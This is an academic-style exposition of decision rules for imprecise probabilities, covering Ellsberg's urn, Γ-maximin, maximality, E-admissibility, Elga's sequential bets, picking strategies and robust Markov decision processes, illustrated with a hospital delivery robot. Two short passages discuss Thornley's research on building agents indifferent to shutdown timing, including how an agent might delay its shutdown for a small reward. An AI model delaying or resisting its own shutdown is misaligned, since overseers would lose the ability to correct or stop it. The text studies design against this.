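Many people prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. No single probability function fits both preferences. If $r$, $b$ and $y$ are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference requires $r>b$, while the second requires $b+y>r+y$, which means $b>r$.

Γ-maximin recommends this pattern, since 1/3 is more than 0 and 2/3 is more than 1/3. The Hurwicz rule does too if $\lambda$ is more than one half. Under minimax expected regret, both choices are ties, because every bet has a maximum regret of 1/3. Maximality and E-admissibility permit the pattern but also permit its reverse, so neither explains why someone would *prefer* the known chances.

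How much the urn supports caution is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the pattern as robust but far from universal, and cites experiments that found it less often than people usually assume. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain it as a habit from ordinary life, where anyone who offers you a bet may have rigged the odds. Someone with a single probability function could have this suspicion. It would give the robot no reason for caution, because nobody blocks corridor A in response to the robot's choice. Katie Steele adds that a credal set justifies the pattern only if the person's belief is really indeterminate. Someone who has a precise opinion about the blue marbles but can't say what it is still has a single probability, and no single probability fits both choices.

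Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave Γ-maximin a more formal defence in 1989. Their axioms keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, and they require an agent to rank one option at least as high as another if its result is at least as good in every state. Their weaker version of independence applies only when two options are mixed with a third that has the same value in every state, and it requires the agent's preference between the two to stay the same. A further axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that a lottery between two options the agent likes equally be at least as good as either. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of probability functions.

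Both changes fit the urn example. A bet on blue and a bet on yellow might each have no chance of winning, but a fair coin toss between them wins one time in three whatever the mix of blue and yellow. Bets III and IV are bets I and II with a win on yellow added, so under full independence an agent who prefers I to II must also prefer III to IV. The weaker axiom doesn't require this, because a bet on yellow pays different amounts in different states.

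The theorem doesn't show that the robot should take corridor B, because it assumes completeness, which supporters of the permissive rules deny. The set of probabilities also comes from the agent's preferences, not its evidence, so a robot with the same reports could satisfy every axiom by acting on the single value 0.85 and taking corridor A.

### What the worst case leaves out

Suppose corridor A were worth 13 when clear instead of 10. Its expected utility would range from 7.8 to 11.7, and under Γ-maximin the robot would still choose B, giving up a possible gain of 3.7 to avoid a possible loss of 0.2. Troffaes describes the rule as the best an agent can do in a game against an opponent who sets the probabilities to hurt it, and as suitable for someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution. Such a game may be a fair description of some security problems, but the robot has no opponent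 setting the probability that the corridor is blocked.

The Hurwicz rule softens this result. With the improved corridor, it selects A for any $\lambda$ below about 0.95. But the robot's evidence doesn't determine what $\lambda$ should be. A deeper defect, which the rule shares with Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax, is that it depends only on the two end points.

Bradley uses a coin of unknown bias to show how these rules can go wrong. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. Depending on the bias, the expected value of each bet could be anything from nothing to £1, so all three rules rate them equal, although the first bet is never worse and is usually far better. If the second bet also pays a guaranteed penny, all three rules require you to choose it over the first.

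Minimax expected regret avoids this. The single toss falls short of the best bet by at most a penny, but the ten tosses might fall short by about 69 pence. However, the rule's ranking of two options can depend on a third. If someone closes corridor A, which the robot wasn't going to use, the regret for B falls to 0.15, because D is now the best alternative at $p=0.9$. The regret for D is still 0.9, so the robot switches from D to B. A defender could say that the switch makes sense because regret is about what you could have had. That is more convincing for a person who will feel the regret than for a robot whose table of utilities already includes everything it cares about.

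Γ-maximin also violates independence. In another of Bradley's examples, you choose between two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and the second pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. Your choice counts only if a die lands odd. If it lands even, you get £6 on tails and nothing on heads whichever bet you chose, so independence requires you to ignore that case. Γ-maximin selects the second bet if you evaluate only the odd case, because that bet guarantees £2 and the first guarantees nothing. But it selects the first bet if you evaluate the whole arrangement, because the first then guarantees an average of at least £3, compared with £1 for the second.

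A defender can reply that the £6 does matter, because it pays out on tails, when the first bet pays nothing, and so protects you against the unknown coin. Yellow matters in Ellsberg's urn for the same reason. Anyone who accepts the usual preferences in that example as rational has already given up full independence and can't consistently object to its failure here. But agents who violate independence can do badly over a series of choices, where some would pay to avoid free information.

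Γ-maximin chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected value, but that option may not be the best under any probability in the range. Schervish and colleagues describe two bets on opposite sides of an event whose probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. Each bet pays 1 if it wins, and the alternative is a sure 0.4. Γ-maximin requires taking the 0.4, since each bet's expected value could be as low as 0.25. But at every probability in the range, one of the bets has an expected value of at least 0.5.

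### The case for leaving options open

Walley says that an agent prefers $b$ to $a$ if it would pay some definite amount to have $b$ instead, which means that the lowest expected value of the difference, $\underline E(b-a)$, is greater than zero. The robot would pay anything less than 0.8 to switch from C to B, because B is better by at least that much across the robot's range of probabilities. It wouldn't pay anything to switch from A to B, or from B to A. On this view the evidence supports no preference between A and B. Walley therefore permits every maximal option. He allows an agent to select one of them by its worst-case value, but only Γ-maximin requires this.

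Levi agrees that the robot has no preference between A and B, but thinks Walley permits too much. He argues that you should choose an option only if it is best under at least one probability you still regard as permissible, just as you should judge a proposition true only if you haven't ruled it out.

He supports this with an example about an event of completely unknown probability. One bet wins $55 if the event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't, a second does the reverse, and you may refuse both. Refusing is never best, since one of the bets is always worth at least $5. If each bet instead wins $45 or loses $55, both are worth −$5 at a probability of one half, so refusing is best there. E-admissibility forbids refusing in the first version and permits it in the second. Maximality permits refusing in both, because it only compares options in pairs, and no pair is ranked in either version.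 Levi concludes that maximality ignores information about how much better or worse the options are. The same happens with D. If it were better by 0.3 in both states, it would be worth 8.1 at $p=0.8$ and would rank first for some members, but maximality permits it either way.

Bradley prefers maximality. E-admissibility permits D in a choice between A and D, and in a choice between B and D, but forbids it when all three are available. Bradley finds it odd that an option could be acceptable against each rival separately but not against both together. Levi replies that this would be a fault only if choosing D over A committed the robot to a particular value of $p$. The robot makes no such commitment, since its beliefs are indeterminate.

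It is also unclear why an option must be best under some probability, when nobody requires an option to be best in some state. Corridor B is best in neither state, since A is better when A is clear and C is better when A is blocked. But B is the best choice at $p=0.6$, because it does fairly well in both states. A supporter of maximality could defend D similarly, because it does fairly well under every probability. Levi could answer that at $p=0.6$ the robot has weights for averaging the states, but it has none for averaging the members of the committee. This seems right, but it shows only that the robot has no expected-utility argument *for* D, not that taking D would be a mistake if lotteries weren't available.

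### When a rule permits almost everything

If the robot knew nothing about corridor A, its range for $p$ would run from 0 to 1. Maximality would then permit all four corridors, and E-admissibility would exclude only D. Both rules can also permit options that look plainly bad. For example, they permit the ten-toss bet with the added penny, because that bet is slightly better if the coin can never land heads.

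Bradley accepts that this is a weakness, but argues that we should read a permissive rule as a list of rejections. A vegetarian who crosses the meat dishes off a menu isn't claiming that everything left is equally good. On this reading, a reasonable choice must be maximal, but being maximal may not be enough. Such a rule also becomes more useful as evidence comes in. Troffaes points out that under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, narrowing the credal set can remove options but never add them. If new reports put $p$ between 0.85 and 0.9, all three rules leave only corridor A. With the full range from 0.6 to 0.9, the robot still has to choose among the remaining options.

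A 2022 blog post, *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities*, examines whether an agent that uses one of these rules would choose to keep using it. In its example, the agent's probability for one of two states ranges from 0.3 to 0.4. The agent expects to face a choice among three options with whole-number payoffs, and it considers every such choice equally likely. By its own standard, each of six rules, including Γ-maximin, the Hurwicz rule, maximality and E-admissibility, does worse than maximising expected utility with a probability of 0.35 for that state.

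For the permissive rules, this result depends on the post's assumption that the agent picks at random from the permitted options. An agent that always acted on a probability of 0.35 would never violate maximality or E-admissibility, because 0.35 is in its range. So the result counts against picking at random, not against permitting more than one option. Γ-maximin can't be defended this way, because it forbids some of the choices that an agent acting on 0.35 would make.

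People who must inspect the permitted options have a more practical complaint, because a long list may be of little help to them. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty*, let the decision maker set a limit $k$ on the number of options. In their preferred version, the rule selects the set $S$ of that size with the lowest value of

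$$\max_{b\notin S}\;\min_{a\in S}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\,[E_P(b)-E_P(a)]$$

The best substitute for an omitted option $b$ is the kept option that $b$ could beat by the least. The set's score is the largest possible loss from replacing an omitted option with its best substitute. If the lowest score is negative, every omitted option is worse than some kept option under every probability, and the rule returns the maximal options.

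With $k=1$, this is minimax expected regret, so the robot gets D. With $k=2$, it gets A and B, and the most it could lose by leaving out the other two is 0.15, the amount by which D beats B at $p=0.9$. With $k=3$, it gets A, B and D. The best single corridor isn't part of the best pair, so one can't build the list by starting with D and adding to it. Nakharutai and colleagues found the same thing in their examples.

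They tested the rule on 500 random problems, each with twenty options, of which six were maximal. With $k=2$, it returned only maximal options in 99.2% of the problems, and with $k$ from 4 to 6 it did so in all of them. Another version swaps the order of the maximum over omitted options and the minimum over kept ones. It is much faster to compute when $k$ is large, but with $k=6$ it returned only maximal options in 44% of the problems. Both versions always return at least one maximal option.

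In one of the paper's applications, a program must predict whether each of three labels applies to an item, and maximality permits all eight possible answers. When limited to two answers, the paper's preferred version returned a pair that differed only on the most uncertain label, while the faster version returned a pair that disagreed on all three. Which pair is more useful depends on what the person reading them can check.

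The limit $k$ depends on how many options someone is willing to inspect, not on the evidence. This makes sense for an investor comparing a few portfolios, or for a robot that can show its shortlist to the staff. A robot with nobody to ask would have to set $k=1$ and end up in corridor D.

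## Choosing consistently among the options a rule permits

If a permissive rule allows both corridors, the delivery robot can pick either one. But if it has to pick more than once, each pick may be permissible and the full sequence may still be one the robot would never have chosen.

### Trading a dollar away

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) describes the standard one, which works against an agent whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose you prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. You choose B over A, pay a little to swap B for C, and pay a little more to swap C for A. You end up with A and less money, though you could have taken A at the start.

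Incomplete preferences allow a similar series of trades. Suppose the holidaymaker who is torn between skiing and the beach has the skiing trip plus a dollar. Someone offers to swap it for the beach trip, and she may accept, since she prefers neither. He then offers to swap the beach trip for the skiing trip without the dollar, and she may accept that too. If she makes both trades, she ends up with her original trip but has lost the dollar.

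The holidaymaker's trades are only a weak money pump, because her preferences permit each trade but don't require it, as circular preferences would. Martin Peterson, who used trades of this kind against Hare's prospectism, argues that a theory is unacceptable if it even permits choices that you know in advance will lead to a sure loss.

One reply is that she should never accept an option if she has already given up something she prefers to it. If she had swapped skiing with the dollar for the beach trip, she would then refuse to swap the beach trip for skiing without the dollar. She still wouldn't need to rank skiing against the beach, and if she had started with the beach trip, she could swap it for skiing with or without the dollar.

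This reply matters for a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who has suggested building artificial agents that have no preference between being shut down earlier and being shut down later, so that they won't go out of their way to prevent or cause a shutdown. One worry is that money pumps would push a capable agent towards complete preferences. Thornley and Sami Petersen have both answered that an agent can avoid such losses by following a rule like the holidaymaker's.

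### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, raises the same difficulty for agents who assign an event a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose you know that someone will offer you two bets on tomorrow's weather, one right after the other. You care only about money, and your opinion about the weather won't change between the bets.

| | Rain | No rain |
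|---|---|---|
| Bet against rain (offered first) | −$10 | $15 |
| Bet on rain (offered second) | $15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 |

Let $r$ be the probability of rain. The bet against rain is worth $15-25r$, so an agent with a single probability accepts it if $r$ is below 0.6. The bet on rain is worth $25r-10$, so the agent accepts it if $r$ is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so such an agent never refuses both bets.

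Now suppose your probability of rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The bet against rain has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and the bet on rain between −$7.50 and $10. If you apply maximality or E-admissibility to each bet when it is offered, the rule allows you to refuse both. You would then get nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed you $5.

Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do this, though he admits he has no further argument for the claim. He reports that Levi considered a similar case and accepted the result. Levi saw no duty to use the same probability in different choices, and thought such a duty would make our judgements of probability too rigid over time.

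A strict rule would prevent the loss. Under the midpoint rule, for example, you would treat the chance of rain as 45% and accept both bets. You would also set the value of a $100 rain ticket, which pays only if it rains, at exactly $45. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range of probabilities, since it would be odd for evidence too weak to determine a single probability to determine an exact price.

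### Looking ahead

Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga's calculation evaluates each bet separately. You do better if you use Γ-maximin and look ahead. If you have already accepted the bet against rain, adding the bet on rain guarantees you $5, while refusing it could leave you with an expected loss of $5, so you would accept. If you have refused the bet against rain, you would also refuse the bet on rain, because its expected value could be as low as −$7.50. Your first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so you should accept the bet against rain.

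Elga conceded this point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), but noted that Γ-maximin has a different problem: it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose a bet pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads and tomorrow is rainy, or if it lands tails and tomorrow is dry. The alternative is a sure $4. Before you see the coin, the bet is worth $5 at every value of $r$, so you take it. If you see heads, you win only if it rains, and the bet could be worth as little as $1. If you see tails, it could be worth as little as $2. You would take the $4 in either case, so under Γ-maximin you should pay up to $1 not to see the coin.

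Looking ahead doesn't solve the problem for the permissive rules. Chandler weakens Elga's principle so that it applies only to agents that are certain they will choose rationally later, remember what they did and keep the same opinion about the weather. Γ-maximin satisfies the weaker principle, but E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance violate it because they leave the later choice open. An agent that can't predict what it will do about the bet on rain may refuse the bet against rain because some committee members think rain likely, then refuse the bet on rain because others think it unlikely.

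Several philosophers have proposed rules that make the committee act together. Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) counts an act as determinately permissible if every member permits it and determinately impermissible if none does. If only some members permit it, there is no fact about whether it is permissible. Refusing either bet falls in this last group, but refusing both is determinately impermissible because no member permits the pair. This is the right verdict on the sequence, but it gives less help to someone who has just refused the bet against rain and wants to know whether she may refuse the next one, since there is still no fact about whether that single act is permissible.

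In *Credal Dilemmas*, Moss compares an agent with imprecise probabilities to someone in a moral dilemma. On her account, the agent identifies with one member of the committee and acts on that member's opinion. It can change members, but rarely does, and hardly ever in the moment between two bets. The rule in Sud's *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (2013) forbids a first step that could lead to a sequence no member ranks best, if another first step could not. The agent must therefore accept the bet against rain, so it cannot take only the bet on rain, which is the best plan for every member with $r$ above 0.6. At $r=0.8$, that plan is worth $10, twice as much as taking both bets.

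Bradley (2019) argues in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* that these proposals share a drawback. In his example, an agent faces the choices from Ellsberg's urn one after the other, with a separate draw for each. No committee member strictly prefers the known chances both times, so none of the three proposals justifies the usual cautious pattern. They forbid refusing both of Elga's bets for the same reason. A member who thinks red and blue equally likely would be indifferent in each choice, but would prefer the bet on blue if it paid slightly more. Bradley thinks this matters because such caution is one of the main reasons for using credal sets.

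### Whether past refusals can matter

Elga also considers rules that let the first refusal constrain the second choice. Under one, refusing the bet against rain narrows your range from 10–80% to 60–80%, so you will accept the bet on rain. He objects that this changes your belief without new evidence. By the same rule, if you could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, putting on the poncho would make you confident that it was going to rain.

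On another proposal, your beliefs stay the same, but when you refuse the bet against rain you also form a plan to accept the bet on rain. Elga's counterexample is Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she is offered the bet on rain after refusing the bet against it. In another, she is offered only the bet on rain. Accepting or refusing that bet has the same consequences in both situations, so rationality can't require her to accept it in the first and leave her free to refuse it in the second. If she doesn't mind breaking plans, Elga finds a bare rule against breaking them no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors. For the same reason, he rejects the view that each refusal is rational but the sequence isn't.

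The same objection applies to the holidaymaker who won't accept skiing without the dollar because she once had it with the dollar. But the objection is weaker against a policy than against a requirement. She is permitted to keep the beach trip or give it up, so she breaks no rule by letting her past trades decide. A designer who wants a machine to avoid sure losses can build in such a policy without claiming that every rational agent must have it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that a sequence of imprecise choices can be reasonable and that Elga's assumptions are too strong.

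However, memory can't prevent every loss of this kind. An agent that faces only one choice has nothing to remember, but it may still have a bad plan for the choices it might have faced.

### Choosing a strategy before the task arrives

Suppose corridor B is worth 7 on busy nights and 8.5 on quiet ones, and half of all nights are busy. Corridor A is still worth 10 if clear and 0 if blocked, with $p$ between 0.6 and 0.9, and the traffic in B is independent of whether A is clear. The robot will make one delivery tonight, but its designers must program it before they know whether the night will be busy.

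A is worth between 6 and 9, so maximality and E-admissibility permit both corridors on either kind of night. That gives the designers four possible programs:

| Busy night | Quiet night | Expected utility | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | $7.75$ | $p$ up to 0.7 |
| A | B | $4.25+5p$ | $p$ from 0.7 to 0.85 |
| A | A | $10p$ | $p$ from 0.85 up |
| B | A | $3.5+5p$ | no value of $p$ |

The last program uses corridor B only on busy nights. It breaks no rule on either kind of night, but using B only on quiet nights is better by 0.75 at every value of $p$.

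Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call such a program a picking strategy. It selects one option from each decision the agent might face, and its value depends on the options it selects. Let $\mu(D)$ be the probability of facing decision $D$, and let $s(D)$ be the option that strategy $s$ selects there. If the decision the agent faces is independent of the state of the world, the strategy's expected utility under $P$ is

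$$EU_P(s)=\sum_D \mu(D)\,EU_P(s(D))$$

One can apply a decision theory to the choice between strategies, including those that follow the theory's own advice. A theory undermines itself if it forbids all the strategies that follow its advice. Expected utility theory never undermines itself, because a strategy's expected utility is a sum over the options it chooses, and that sum is highest when each of those options has the highest expected utility available.

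Some theories that allow for dislike of risk undermine themselves. Suppose an investor thinks there is an 11% chance that her stockbroker will have to choose between a sure £1 million and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of £5 million and otherwise nothing. If the choice doesn't arise, she gets £1 million anyway. She might take the gamble if she faced the choice herself, but tell the broker to refuse it, since refusing makes £1 million certain. Her theory then requires taking the gamble but recommends a strategy that refuses it. Pettigrew and colleagues compare such a theory to David Lewis's imaginary consumer magazine, which rated a rival magazine a best buy and itself unacceptable.

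Their main argument against such theories is that it can't be irrational to follow the correct theory of rational choice. People can reasonably bind themselves in advance when they expect temptation to change how they choose, as Ulysses did before he passed the Sirens, but the investor expects no such change. A defender could say that the theory was meant only for ordinary choices, not for choices between strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that these theories depend only on probabilities and utilities, and that for any choice between strategies there is an ordinary gamble with the same probabilities and utilities.

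The test is limited, because a theory that permitted everything would pass it. But it avoids two weaknesses of money pumps that Pettigrew describes in his earlier paper. First, one bad sequence of choices doesn't show that a theory does badly overall, because it may do well elsewhere. Second, some philosophers don't think a person is irrational merely because choices made at different times fit together badly. The first doesn't affect the test because the robot's designers weigh every case by its probability, and the second doesn't because the robot makes only one choice.

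### How the rules judge themselves

Γ-maximin passes the test in the corridor example, where it selects B on both kinds of night and this program also has the highest worst-case value, 7.75. It fails when two choices depend on the unknown probability in opposite ways. In the urn example, suppose that each bet pays £10 if it wins, that the bets on blue and on "red or yellow" also pay a guaranteed £1, and that you are equally likely to face either of Ellsberg's choices. Γ-maximin selects red in one choice and "blue or yellow" in the other. Exactly one of these bets wins whichever marble you draw, so this strategy averages £5. Exactly one of the rejected bets also wins, and each pays the extra pound, so the opposite strategy averages £6. When Γ-maximin is applied to whole strategies, it therefore rules out the strategy made up of the bets it selects in the individual choices.

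Without the extra pound, both strategies average £5. The cautious agent gives up a pound in each choice to get known chances, but across the two choices the unknown chances cancel out anyway. This weakens Bradley's objection to the rules that forbid the cautious pattern, at least for an agent that thinks it is equally likely to face either choice.

E-admissibility doesn't undermine itself in this way. A strategy that maximises expected utility under one member of the credal set always chooses options the rule permits, and the rule also permits the strategy as a whole. But if the decision and the state are independent under every member, E-admissibility permits only strategies of this kind, except that a strategy may depart from this in decisions that have no chance of arising. For the robot, this excludes the program that uses B only on busy nights, because although B maximises expected utility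 on busy nights under some members and A does on quiet nights under others, no member yields both results.

Maximality also permits every strategy that follows a single member, and may permit others. Suppose only one night in ten is busy. Using B only on busy nights is now worth $0.7+9p$, and using it only on quiet nights is worth $7.65+p$. At $p=0.9$, using B only on busy nights is worth 8.8 and using it only on quiet nights is worth 8.55, so the busy-nights program, which looked foolish before, is no longer worse throughout the range. No other program in the table beats it throughout the range either, so maximality permits it.

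A lottery can still beat it. The robot could take A on every busy night, and on quiet nights take B with probability 1/9 and A otherwise. This is worth $0.85+9p$, which is 0.15 more at every $p$. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that if such lotteries are available, maximality permits only strategies that follow a single member. The same holds without lotteries if the agent has a precise probability for each decision it might face, and those decisions vary enough that exact ties have probability zero.

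The robot will only ever face one of the two kinds of night. If it knows that tonight is busy, it can take B without making any mistake, and what it would have done on a quiet night seems irrelevant. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge this doubt about whether an agent needs to coordinate with choices it never faces. The doubt is weaker for the designers, who don't yet know what tonight will be like. If they install the bad program in a hundred robots, half of them facing busy nights, they can expect to lose 75 in total whatever the value of $p$.

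### Why tossing a coin often loses

If busy and quiet nights are equally likely, a robot that chooses between the permitted corridors by tossing a fair coin gets $3.875+5p$ on average. It would get $4.25+5p$ by using A on busy nights and B on quiet nights. Both methods send the robot down A half the time, but the coin sometimes sends it down B on busy nights and A on quiet ones. Tossing the coin is therefore worse by 0.375 on average at every value of $p$, and both permissive rules forbid it.

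More generally, a lottery loses in this example if it has the robot sometimes take B on busy nights and sometimes take A on quiet nights, because the robot could move some of its trips down B from busy nights to quiet ones. But the robot may toss a coin on quiet nights if it always takes A on busy ones, because A and B tie on quiet nights at $p=0.85$.

The same goes for the original choice between A and a corridor B that is always worth 8. A coin toss is permissible there because both corridors are worth 8 at $p=0.8$. If the credal set contained only the values 0.7 and 0.9, a coin toss would be worth 7.5 at 0.7 and 8.5 at 0.9. E-admissibility would then forbid the toss, because B would be better at 0.7 and A would be better at 0.9.

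Pettigrew and colleagues reach the same conclusion about an agent that doesn't randomise but can't predict what it will pick. If it assigns a definite probability to picking each permitted option, the calculation is the same as for a lottery. Drawing a committee member at random and obeying that member on every kind of night doesn't help either. If the robot is equally likely to obey a member who always takes B or one who always takes A, the plan is also worth $3.875+5p$ before the draw. The designers do better if they choose a member without a lottery, for example by telling the robot to act as if $p$ were 0.75.

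Thornley's proposal for artificial agents shows why a designer might still want a lottery. He and his collaborators have trained agents to choose randomly between earlier and later shutdown. Suppose such an agent is equally likely to face this choice with a small bonus for later shutdown or with no bonus. If it tosses a coin each time, it gets the bonus a quarter of the time. If it chooses later shutdown only when there is a bonus, it gets the bonus half the time, and the overall chance of each shutdown time stays the same. But an agent that chose this way would delay its shutdown for a small reward, which the design is meant to prevent, so the designers may be glad to forgo the extra bonuses.

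### Whether this amounts to having one probability

If the robot must pick as though it had a single value of $p$, it is unclear what purpose the range still serves. Pettigrew and colleagues admit that an agent using E-admissibility has to pick as if its credal set stood for a true probability that it couldn't identify. Levi wanted to keep indeterminate belief separate from not knowing the true probability. They leave open how far the resulting view differs from one on which the evidence permits several probability functions and each agent adopts one. Elga's conclusion is compatible with the latter, since he requires a rational agent to have a single probability function but doesn't require the evidence to determine which one.

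A robot that has adopted $p=0.75$ thinks corridor B, at 8, is better than A, at 7.5. A robot that keeps the full range may also pick B as part of a consistent strategy, but it doesn't think B is better. It could truthfully tell the hospital staff that its evidence favours neither corridor.

A strategy can also commit the robot to less than adopting a single probability would. Using A on busy nights and B on quiet ones fits every value of $p$ from 0.7 to 0.85. If a new kind of night turns up on which B is worth 8, the robot can take either corridor and remain consistent, whereas a robot that had adopted 0.75 would have to take B. If B were worth only 6.5, the first robot would have to take A to remain consistent. In effect, each commitment narrows the range the robot uses for choosing. This resembles the narrowing proposal that Elga rejected, but the robot's beliefs don't change, so this approach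 avoids his objection about the poncho.

The robot has less of this freedom when it plans for more kinds of night. If B could be worth any amount between 6 and 9, a consistent program would need a single cut-off, taking A whenever B is worth less than that amount and B whenever it is worth more. A cut-off of 7.5 is the same as acting on $p=0.75$. So an agent that plans for a wide enough variety of choices behaves the same way whether it picks consistently or adopts one probability function. The range remains only in what the agent believes and in how it may respond to choices it didn't foresee.

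## Ties between plans that are equally good in the worst case

A delivery usually takes many moves, and what the robot can do next depends on how the last move turned out. If the robot knows the probabilities only as ranges, it can apply Γ-maximin to whole plans. But plans that tie in the worst case may perform very differently under other probabilities in those ranges.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example that can be described as a robot facing two doors, exactly one of which is unlocked. A delivery is worth 1 through the left door and 4 through the right, but each failed attempt halves the value.

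| Plan | Left door is unlocked | Right door is unlocked | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try left, then right | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Try left twice, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Try right, then left | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

No plan can guarantee more than 1, so the first two plans tie for best. Yet in the second plan, the robot pushes again at a door it has just found locked. This doesn't lower the plan's worst-case value, because the robot wastes that attempt only when the right door is unlocked, and even then the plan is worth 1.

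### Markov decision processes and their robust version

The standard model for planning over many steps is a Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a finite set of states, such as the robot's possible positions, and a starting state (or a probability for each)
- a finite set of actions
- transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$
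- a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now.

A state here is the robot's current situation. Unlike a state in Savage's tables, it is something the robot can observe and its actions change. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

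A policy assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to each state. To find the best policy when the probabilities are known, a planner can use value iteration. It starts with any guess at the value of each state and repeatedly replaces the guesses with

$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_n(s')\Big]$$

Each new guess is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, according to the previous guesses. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 rounds reduce it to under 1% of its original size.

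A robust Markov decision process has a set $\mathcal P$ of transition functions instead of a single one. Let $\rho^{\pi}_P$ be the expected total discounted reward, or return, of policy $\pi$ under the transition function $P$. A robust policy is one with the highest value of

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\rho^{\pi}_P$$

For a decision with only one step, this is Γ-maximin.

Robust value iteration works in the same way as ordinary value iteration, but it uses the worst transition probabilities in each round:

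$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_{\pi(s)}\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,V_n(s')\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal P_s$ is the set of possible transition probabilities out of state $s$. The method finds the worst case separately for each state, so it needs a condition called rectangularity. The full set of possible transition probabilities is s-rectangular if the probabilities out of each state can take any of their possible values, regardless of the probabilities out of other states. For example, if two corridors may be slippery and their floors get wet independently, the set is s-rectangular. It may not be if the same cleaner mops both, because the condition of one floor is then evidence about the other. Under a stricter condition, (s,a)-rectangularity, the probabilities for different actions in the same state can also vary independently.

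With an s-rectangular set, the robot may have to randomise to get the best guarantee. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, each of two actions guarantees nothing by itself, but taking the first with probability $\sqrt3-1$ (about 73%) and the second otherwise guarantees about 0.85. Randomising protects the robot because each action does well under the transition probabilities that are bad for the other. A coin toss between blue and yellow gave the same kind of protection in Ellsberg's urn.

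### Waiting at one of two desks

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-state example to show how much plans that tie in the worst case can differ in other cases. A robot is either idle or busy. It earns 1 for each minute it is busy, and after each such minute it has an even chance of becoming idle. An idle robot earns nothing and waits at one of two desks. In any minute, a job arrives at the first desk with probability $\xi$ and at the second with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9.

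Let $q$ be the chance that an idle robot gets a job in the next minute, which is $\xi$ at the first desk and $2\xi$ at the second. The values of being idle and being busy satisfy

$$V_{\text{idle}}=0.9\,[\,qV_{\text{busy}}+(1-q)V_{\text{idle}}\,]\qquad V_{\text{busy}}=1+0.9\,[\,0.5V_{\text{idle}}+0.5V_{\text{busy}}\,]$$

The second equation gives $V_{\text{busy}}=(1+0.45V_{\text{idle}})/0.55$. Putting this into the first gives

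$$V_{\text{idle}}=\frac{0.9q}{0.055+0.09q}$$

| | $\xi=0$ | $\xi=0.01$ | $\xi=0.1$ | $\xi=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait at the first desk | 0 | 0.16 | 1.41 | 4.5 |
| Always wait at the second desk | 0 | 0.32 | 2.47 | 6.21 |

At $\xi=0$ no jobs ever arrive, so every policy is worth 0, including every lottery between the desks. Since no policy can be worth less than 0, they all have the same worst case and all count as robust. But the formula rises with $q$, so waiting at the second desk is better at every other value of $\xi$. (The caption to the paper's graph of this example names always taking the first action as the better policy. This is a slip, since the text and the formula both favour always taking the second.)

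Maximality and E-admissibility also permit the first desk, because the committee member who thinks $\xi=0$ ranks the desks equal. Troffaes's first step, removing dominated options, would exclude it.

### Best-effort policies

Abate and colleagues build the same step into robust planning. They say that policy $\pi$ strictly dominates policy $\pi'$ if

$$\rho^{\pi}_P\ge\rho^{\pi'}_P\ \text{ for every } P\in\mathcal P,\quad\text{and}\quad \rho^{\pi}_P>\rho^{\pi'}_P\ \text{ for at least one } P\in\mathcal P$$

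A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. An optimal robust best-effort policy is both robust and best-effort.

Neither property implies the other. In the two-door example, trying left twice is robust but not best-effort, because trying left and then right is never worse and sometimes better. Trying right first is not robust, but it is best-effort, because no other plan gets both 4 when the right door is unlocked and at least 0.5 when the left one is. Trying left and then right has both properties.

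Abate and colleagues prove that every s-rectangular robust Markov decision process has a robust policy that no other policy strictly dominates. Grand-Clément gives a short argument for the case of finitely many models. A robust policy with the highest sum of returns over all the models, among robust policies, cannot be strictly dominated. A policy that dominated it would do at least as well in every model and better in at least one, so it would also be robust and have a higher sum, which is impossible.

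There seems to be no reason to choose a robust policy that isn't best-effort. In the desk example, all but one of the committee members prefer the second desk, and the other is indifferent. The choice also avoids the difficulties of Hare's game, where the prizes are incomparable, because every return here is a number on the same scale.

### Pareto efficiency in robust optimisation

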